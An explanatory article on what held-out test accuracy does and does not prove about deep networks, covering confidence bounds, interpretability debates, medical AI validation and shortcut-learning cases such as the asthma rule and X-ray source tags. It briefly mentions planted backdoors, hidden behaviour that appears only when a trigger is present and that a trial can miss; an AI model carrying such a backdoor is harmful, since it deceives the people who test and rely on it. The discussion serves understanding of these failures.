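# Test accuracy and unexplained decisions in deep neural networks: why hidden failures such as backdoors go unnoticed

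## What does a test-accuracy figure prove, and what does it leave unexplained?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These networks read medical scans, filter email, score loan applications and, as large language models, write text and code. Developers usually justify them with a single number, test accuracy, which is the share of examples kept out of training that the finished network gets right. Statisticians understand well what that number guarantees, but it measures only how often the network was right. For most deep networks, nobody, not even the builders, can explain why a particular input led to a particular output. A network may therefore score well by relying on a shortcut (a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what the task is about), or while carrying a backdoor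 (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

### How a network is built and trained

A deep neural network can sort small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. Each picture is 28 pixels by 28, so the input is 784 brightness values. The network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which the neurons in the next layer take as input. The last layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. "Deep" means only that several layers lie between input and output. A small version with two middle layers of 100 neurons each has 89,400 weights,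 while large language models have billions.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs a batch of labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nothing in the procedure favours a way of reaching the answer that a person would recognise as sensible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of medical research, where researchers may want to find causes but the usual training objective is just to minimise error, which a model can do through correlations alone.

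### What 9,700 right answers out of 10,000 establish

Accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, because a network with enough weights can partly memorise its training data. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, describes error measured this way as optimistically biased, since the same data is used to fit and evaluate the model. Developers therefore keep a held-out test set of labelled examples, which they use only to measure the finished model.

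Test accuracy estimates how accurate a network will be in future use, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. The estimate applies if every test case and every future case is drawn independently from one distribution, meaning a single source with a fixed mix of common and rare, easy and hard cases. The network's true accuracy is its average accuracy over everything that source could produce.

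Say the network gets 9,700 of 10,000 test cases right. The estimate is 97%, and the textbook way to put a 95% interval around it uses the normal approximation, where $\hat p$ is the test accuracy and $n$ the number of test cases:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} \;=\; 0.97 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.97\times 0.03}{10{,}000}} \;\approx\; 0.97 \pm 0.0033$$

So the true accuracy probably lies within about 0.33 percentage points of 97%. The "95%" is the method's success rate. If many teams each drew a fresh test set of this size and computed an interval, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.

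A more cautious calculation rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results, each between 0 and 1, can stray from its true mean $p$:

$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the margin:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.358}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the same expression for scores that run from 0 to 1. With 10,000 cases the margin is about 1.4 points, four times as wide as the first one. It is wider because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a model that is right half the time and whose results therefore vary most, and doesn't take into account that this model is nearly always right. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calls the bound extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1,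 but it involves no approximation and holds for any sample size. If the only concern is that the true error rate may be higher than the measured one, the one-sided version in Gorriz's paper gives a slightly smaller margin of 1.2 points here, which puts the true error rate at no more than 4.2% with 95% confidence.

These guarantees hold only if the model is finished before anyone looks at its test results. If a team scores 100 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best, the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.0 because it has to hold for all 100 at once. If test examples leak into the training data, the bound no longer applies.

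The assumption of a single distribution is harder to guarantee because it concerns the future. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) states that the observations must come from one stationary distribution, meaning one that does not change over time. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it receives in use, and using the model can itself cause it. In Lipton's example, borrowers who know that their credit score depends on their debt ratio can improve the score by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. This changes the relationship between debt ratio and repayment without changing their ability to repay, so the old test accuracy no longer applies to current borrowers.

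When the conditions do hold, the average error on similar inputs will be close to 3%. Neither formula uses the model's weights. Lipton observes that the usual metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct labels, so anyone can compute them for any model. A ten-line rule list and a network with a billion weights get the same guarantee from the same 9,700 right answers, so the guarantee can't contain any information about how either of them reached those answers.

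### What the average hides

A true accuracy of 97% is an average, so some decisions can have a much lower chance of being right. The 300 errors may be spread across the test set or concentrated in one kind of picture. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pictures show a seven with a bar through it, and the network misreads all of them plus 100 other pictures. It still scores 97%, but people who cross their sevens can't rely on it. A developer can find this failure by scoring each group separately, but only for groups that somebody thought to label. A kind of input that turns up once in 100,000 cases also has about a 90% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000. The bound gives no information about inputs that the source would never produce. Lipton cites image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures but misclassify copies with changes too small for a person to see.

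Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google released on November 24, 2026, measured how much of this variation a single accuracy figure leaves out. It put 544 elementary questions, some with images, to 18 models. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

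The team started with social-media posts that showed models failing at simple things. They built a pilot set of 500 questions, used it to separate the failures into single skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and then wrote new questions. They kept a new question only if at least one of five then-current models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers found it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The exam has 136 families of four questions. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the wording, objects or layout change within a family but the underlying logic stays the same. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This helps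 keep them out of later models' training data.

On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the strict rule, a model earns credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this rule, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the exam's lenient measure, which requires only one success in repeated tries, so their lower strict scores did not come from a lack of ability. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across all 18 models.

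A single-try score does not show how a model's errors are distributed. Faisal reports that the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict rule. If its errors fell at random, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.978 to the sixteenth power, or about 70%. The actual strict score is far higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. But the same single-try score would have been compatible with a strict score as low as about 65%, if every error had landed in a different family, or as high as 97.8%, if the errors had filled whole families. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would want to know how the errors were distributed.

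The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The 86% does not measure how reliable these models are on everyday questions in general, because the questions were chosen after some model had answered them wrongly. The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying, since Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-attempt scores. With only 136 families in the sample, a strict score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either side, by the normal approximation.

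### Three things people mean by interpretability

A finer breakdown of the scores shows where a model fails, but not why. To find out why, people turn to interpretability, a term that covers at least three things. The first is a person being able to trace the model's whole calculation from input to output. The second is explaining a single decision, such as a loan application that failed because of the applicant's late payments. The third is predicting how the model will behave on new inputs, including inputs unlike any in the test set.

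People probably treat the three as one because a short rule list offers them all. A larger model may offer one without the others. A decision tree with 50,000 branches gives an exact path for each decision, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A radiographer may learn from experience that a network fails on blurred scans, and so predict those errors without knowing their cause. Explanations of single decisions can also give a false picture of the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warned in 2018 that most methods then available would at best produce "locally reliable but globally misleading explanations" of how a model works.

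Lipton draws a slightly different line, between transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he divides it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has its own meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, still applies this scheme to models meant to be simple enough for people to read.

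Lipton argued that simple kinds of model are not always transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy rule list, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age or weak immunity.

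Post hoc explanations, such as a sentence of text, a heat map over an image, or a list of similar past cases, come from a separate method used after training. The developer gives up no accuracy to get them, but nothing ensures that they reflect the calculation that produced the output. Lipton describes a system in which one model acts and a second, trained on human players' explanations, describes the first model's strategy in words. That description may be plausible and still not match what the first model did.

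His scheme has no separate category for predicting behaviour on new inputs, but he raises it when he discusses trust. He suggests that people deciding whether to hand control to a model may care "not only about how often a model is right" but also about which examples it gets right. This sense matters most for hidden failures, and neither a transparent part nor a persuasive explanation guarantees that we can predict what a model will do on new inputs.

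### Why the weights are not an explanation

People call a network opaque even though its owner can print out every weight. In one respect the owner knows everything, since the weights and the input determine all the activations and hence the output (apart from any deliberate randomness). Somebody could check the digit classifier by hand. At ten seconds for each of its 89,400 multiplications, one picture would take more than ten days without a break. At the same rate, a network with a billion weights would take about 300 years.

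Even with enough time to finish the calculation, the person would not learn why the network answered "seven". After the ten days, they would have the same answer as the computer and a stack of paper showing that neuron 41 had an activation of 2.6 and neuron 42 had none. The calculation would be complete and correct, but it would not include a reason such as "because of the horizontal stroke at the top". The weights aren't labelled with such reasons, so somebody would have to work out what neuron 41 responds to across many pictures, whether that corresponds to anything people have a word for, and whether the answer would have changed without it.

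Even with the weights, the owner doesn't know what the network will do on pictures outside the test set. The owner can run it on any picture, but only one at a time, and even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be 2 to the power 784 possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. Knowing the behaviour on all of them requires a general statement about the calculation that is much shorter than the calculation itself. A short rule list is already such a statement, but for a deep network someone has to discover one, and a short one may not exist.

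Lipton points out that people do no better by this standard. Nobody can read a diagnosis from a doctor's brain cells, and the reasons a doctor gives when asked are a post hoc explanation that may come from a different process than the diagnosis did.

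## Why do people trust accurate models that cannot explain their decisions?

People trust these models partly because accuracy is the easiest property of a model to measure, and researchers, sellers and buyers are used to comparing models by it. Some also argue that a good enough record of success justifies trust even if nobody knows how the model succeeds. Doctors trust many drugs on that basis. But this argument assumes that somebody has tested the model in the conditions where people use it, and there is little sign of such tests for most medical AI on the market.

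### Why accuracy is the figure people compare

Computing a model's test accuracy doesn't require looking inside it, so a competition can rank very different entries within minutes. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a contest for programs that read handwritten digits, using 223,000 images from more than 2,000 writers. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes one method that averaged the predictions of over 1,000 decision trees and misread 0.7% of its test digits, which is close to the limit for human readers.

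Explanations have no score comparable to test accuracy. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a 2016 workshop on interpretability where each member of the closing panel defined the word differently. They roughly agreed that an interpretable model has to be simple, but disagreed about whether the simplest model is the one with the fewest inputs, the sharpest distinctions or the shortest program.

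Buyers often trust accurate models because they have little besides accuracy to judge them by. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that a seller has no obvious way to profit from a simple formula that anyone can copy. A court without the formula or the data behind it can still compare the scores with what defendants later did, so accuracy may be the only thing it can check.

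Some buyers prefer a model they can understand to a more accurate one. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher, offered a large insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

### Breiman's case for putting prediction first

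The best-known source of the view that predictive accuracy should come first is a paper by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician and former consultant. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then fitted the weights and drew conclusions from them. The other 2% treated nature's process as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on data they had set aside.

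Breiman thought the majority were often fooling themselves. Their conclusions were about the formula, and could be wrong if the formula described nature poorly. The standard checks seldom revealed this. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled departure from a straight-line relationship, the usual tests didn't reject the straight line until the departure was extreme. He preferred to check how closely a model's predictions matched the real outcomes for the same cases.

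In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) links this preference to Breiman's early consulting for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one project, Breiman had to use a compound's mass spectrum (a chart of the weights of its fragments) to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. He trained a decision tree on 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others, and it was right about 95% of the time.

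He also believed that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many partly randomised trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Using a forest instead of a single tree cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast-cancer data. On diabetes data the error rate fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, so the accuracy lost by choosing the interpretable model varied widely between problems. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

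Breiman also advised trying to understand why an accurate model works, which people who cite him for accuracy alone leave out. One of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a weighted-sum method that doctors can read, got 17.4%, and a random forest got 12.3%. He then scrambled one measurement at a time to see how much worse the forest became. This identified two measurements, either of which gave an error rate of 14.3% on its own. The regression's weights had identified a different pair, and a regression using only that pair had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

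The opaque forest model gave better information about the disease than the readable model did. But that information was about patients in general, and didn't explain why the forest predicted that a particular patient would die.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine by citing treatments that doctors used without understanding how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

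London accepts that explanations are a good reason for trust in structural engineering, because engineers know nearly all the causes that determine whether a bridge stands. Medical knowledge is much less complete, and treatments based on plausible theories have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because those taking the supplements got more cancer and died more often. A trial result therefore often has better support than the theory meant to explain it. London, like Lipton, also notes that doctors' judgement is partly opaque, for instance when they guess how a drug will suit a patient who is older and sicker than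 anyone in the trial. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is readable, some patients will go undiagnosed, and London sees no assurance that the readability will make up for this.

London doesn't think test accuracy alone is enough, and wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks for which it has been validated. Developers should test it on several sets of data from different settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. Before doctors use it, prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, should compare it with current care on outcomes that matter clinically. Hospitals should then keep auditing it. A model that predicts who will die under normal care, such as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, should not help decide who can do without that care until it has been validated for that task.

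The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's behaviour depends on local equipment and record-keeping, and its maker may update it. A trial also tests a model only on the inputs that occur during it. A diagnostic model with a planted backdoor would do just as well in a trial as a clean one if the trigger never appeared. London's cases all involve mechanisms that nobody had discovered yet, rather than ones that somebody had hidden.

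### Reliability without transparency

Computational reliabilism develops the same intuition into a theory of when people are entitled to believe a computer's output. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies it to medicine. On this view, a doctor may believe a result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. The paper's example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who know that the system is reliable are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. An unreliable system may also get a dose right by luck, but that gives less reason to expect the next dose to be right.

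The theory needs some way to tell that a process is reliable, and it offers four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it
- the record of successful and unsuccessful past uses
- the judgement of experts

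Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't justify trust in a black box. If a second program explains the black box by drawing a heat map, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map is faithful. If the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem with it. This argument seems right about post hoc explanations, but it is much weaker against a short rule list, which needs no second program. They reply to proposals for interpretable models that building them may defeat the purpose of using AI, but this is a claim about accuracy and needs evidence. They are also not entirely consistent, since they present the theory as one that doesn't require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

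Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. A reliable program may warn that a premature baby is at increased risk of a serious infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once and another waits for symptoms because of the side effects, and both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discussed this gap between believing and acting. They found some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that several critics questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, firmly rejects black boxes that act autonomously but finds no equally strong case against all medical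 AI that lacks explanations.

A harder problem for the theory is deciding which process has to be reliable. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. If reliability has to be judged separately for each hospital, then a model's good record at one doesn't justify much belief in its outputs at another.

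Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, gave the most quoted defence of accurate black-box models in 2020. He described a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, and asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In a University of Toronto article, he also points out that people recognise handwritten digits without being able to explain how.

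The surgeon example assumes that both cure rates are known. A randomised trial could measure them, but somebody has to run it. By the standard calculation, a trial with about 200 patients per surgeon would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the example. The example also leaves out the possibility of a third surgeon who cures 90% of patients by a method that others can follow.

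### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that this third option exists far more often than people assume. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Rudin notes that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

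Her main example is COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which she wrote with four colleagues, compared it with a rule list on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. The team's program, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

$$\text{training error} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

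With $\lambda$ set at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. The program proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better on this measure. A typical list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new charge for everyone else.

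The team split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. With this many people, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.1 points, so the result is best treated as a tie. Both accuracies are modest, since 46% of the people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Both methods also wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, so making the model readable did not remove that disparity.

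A short list also reduces the chance of typing errors. Rudin points out that clerks make such errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If they get an average of 1% of its 130 entries wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake.

However, the COMPAS comparison is weak evidence about deep networks. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its maker published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret didn't make it more accurate, but it doesn't test whether a more complex model would be. A 2018 contest provides better evidence. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, in which each input adds a separate amount to the score. She reports that interpretable models performed as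 well as the black boxes on this data, and her team's entry won one of the prizes.

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have nearly the same error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman saw this as a reason to distrust the explanation drawn from any one readable model. Rudin instead argues that if so many good models exist, at least one of them is probably simple. She offers this as a reason to expect interpretable models in many fields, though it doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem.

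The main objection to her case is that most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. She makes her strongest claims about this kind of data and accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. An image classifier takes pixels as input, and a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable.

For images, she proposes a network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it computes the label from those similarity scores. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparisons reveal more about a decision than a heat map does, but less than a rule list, because the layers underneath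 are still an ordinary deep network. A person can see which sparrow's head the network matched, but not what made the two heads count as similar.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, which would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems easier to apply, because a company can report which models it tried but can hardly prove that no other interpretable model would have worked.

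### The Epic sepsis model

Practice can fall far short of the trials that London asks for. One example is a sepsis alarm sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a form of logistic regression, so secrecy rather than complexity kept doctors from examining it, as with COMPAS.

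In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients from a place that had no part in building it. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

Wong's team mainly measured the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had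 not treated with antibiotics in time.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of usefulness here. These figures imply that the model was right about 80% of the time at that threshold. A useless program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients first, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The last change matters because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

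By the standards of computational reliabilism, the original model had been used a lot, but very little had been published about how well it had performed. Wong's team found the failure without seeing the formula, which supports London's view that testing can do what explanation can't. But hospitals were already using the model by the time the team found it.

### How much testing medical AI gets before sale

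Most medical AI devices in the United States reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a clinical trial. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for another 218. Only 41 devices had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one. Another 2025 review, by Lin and colleagues, covered 691 devices cleared through 2023 and found that fewer than 1% of the summaries reported patient outcomes.

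Public summaries can omit studies that companies carried out, and trials sometimes follow clearance, so these counts probably understate the evidence. A program that only measures an organ's volume on a scan may not need a randomised trial. Even so, 12 devices out of 903 is about 1.3%. London's argument supports using an opaque model that has passed the trials he describes, but on these figures it doesn't yet cover most of the devices hospitals can buy.

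In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. A hospital can rely on that result without knowing how the network analyzes a mammogram, as long as its version of the system, its scanners and its patients are similar to those in the trial.

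## How can a model be accurate for the wrong reason?

Neither training nor testing on held-out data checks what a network bases its predictions on. If a shortcut predicts the label in both the training and test data, training doesn't penalize the network for using it, and the test can't reveal it.

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was responding to subtle expressions on his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Researchers now use his name for models that rely on unintended cues.

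### Why training and testing both miss a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When shape no longer matched position, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

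A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that the task is about shape, although people assume it is.

A network that relies on a shortcut can even score higher on a test than one that relies on the right evidence. Suppose a hospital wants a network to sort chest X-rays into sick and healthy, and its test set has 5,000 of each. The appearance of the lungs gives the right answer 90% of the time. A printed mark in the corner, which differs between two X-ray machines, agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time because one machine is in the ward with most of the sick patients. A network that relies on the mark gets 9,500 of the 10,000 X-rays right, compared with 9,000 for one that relies on the lungs.

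Using both cues doesn't reduce the errors. If the cues' errors are independent, the lungs and the mark point to different answers on 1,400 pictures, and the mark is right on 950 of them. Following the mark every time therefore produces the fewest errors, so training pushes the network to do that.

Now suppose both networks are used at a hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis only 50% of the time. The accuracy of the network that relies on the mark drops from 95% to 50%, while the one that relies on the lungs stays at 90%. A developer who picked the network with the higher test accuracy would have picked the one that is 40 points less accurate at this hospital.

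The test set did contain evidence of the problem. The mark disagreed with the diagnosis on 500 test pictures, and the network that relied on the mark got all of them wrong. But a developer would have to suspect the mark before picking out those pictures. If the mark had always agreed with the diagnosis, the test set would have contained no such pictures.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Its measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which Wong's team also used for the sepsis alarm. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression reached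 0.77.

The project also included a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide who could go home, it would have denied that treatment to people who needed it.

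The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, for example that pregnant women were at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up one graph for each input and a few graphs for pairs of inputs. On 4,352 held-out patients it had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also rated asthma patients as low-risk, along with people who had chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. But a doctor could see this in the graphs and delete or redraw the unsafe ones.

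Nobody tested these models on outside data, and such a test might not have shown a drop in performance. If other hospitals also give asthma patients intensive care, the rule predicts deaths well there too. The harm begins only when a hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the same model is good for health insurance but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. So whether a cue is a shortcut depends partly on what the prediction is used for.

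### The source tag on the horse pictures

Such a rule is easy to spot in a readable model, but in image classifiers researchers have to look for it by other means. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that turns small patches of an image into statistics and applies a linear formula to them. They were scored on average precision, which is high for horses if a model ranks the pictures with a horse above those without one. On horses, the deep network scored 81.6% and the older model 80.5%.

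The team then made heat maps that showed how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag. Nobody had noticed these tags when the benchmark was set up.

To check that the tag mattered, the team edited it out of a horse picture, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. The team didn't test either model on a different collection of photographs, so they couldn't say how far accuracy would fall. They expected the older model to miss horses in the real world.

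The deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program grouped similar maps together.

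### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a model's performance fell on data from outside its training sources. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

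Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify an image's source, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but hiding it wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it as NIH with at least 95% certainty.

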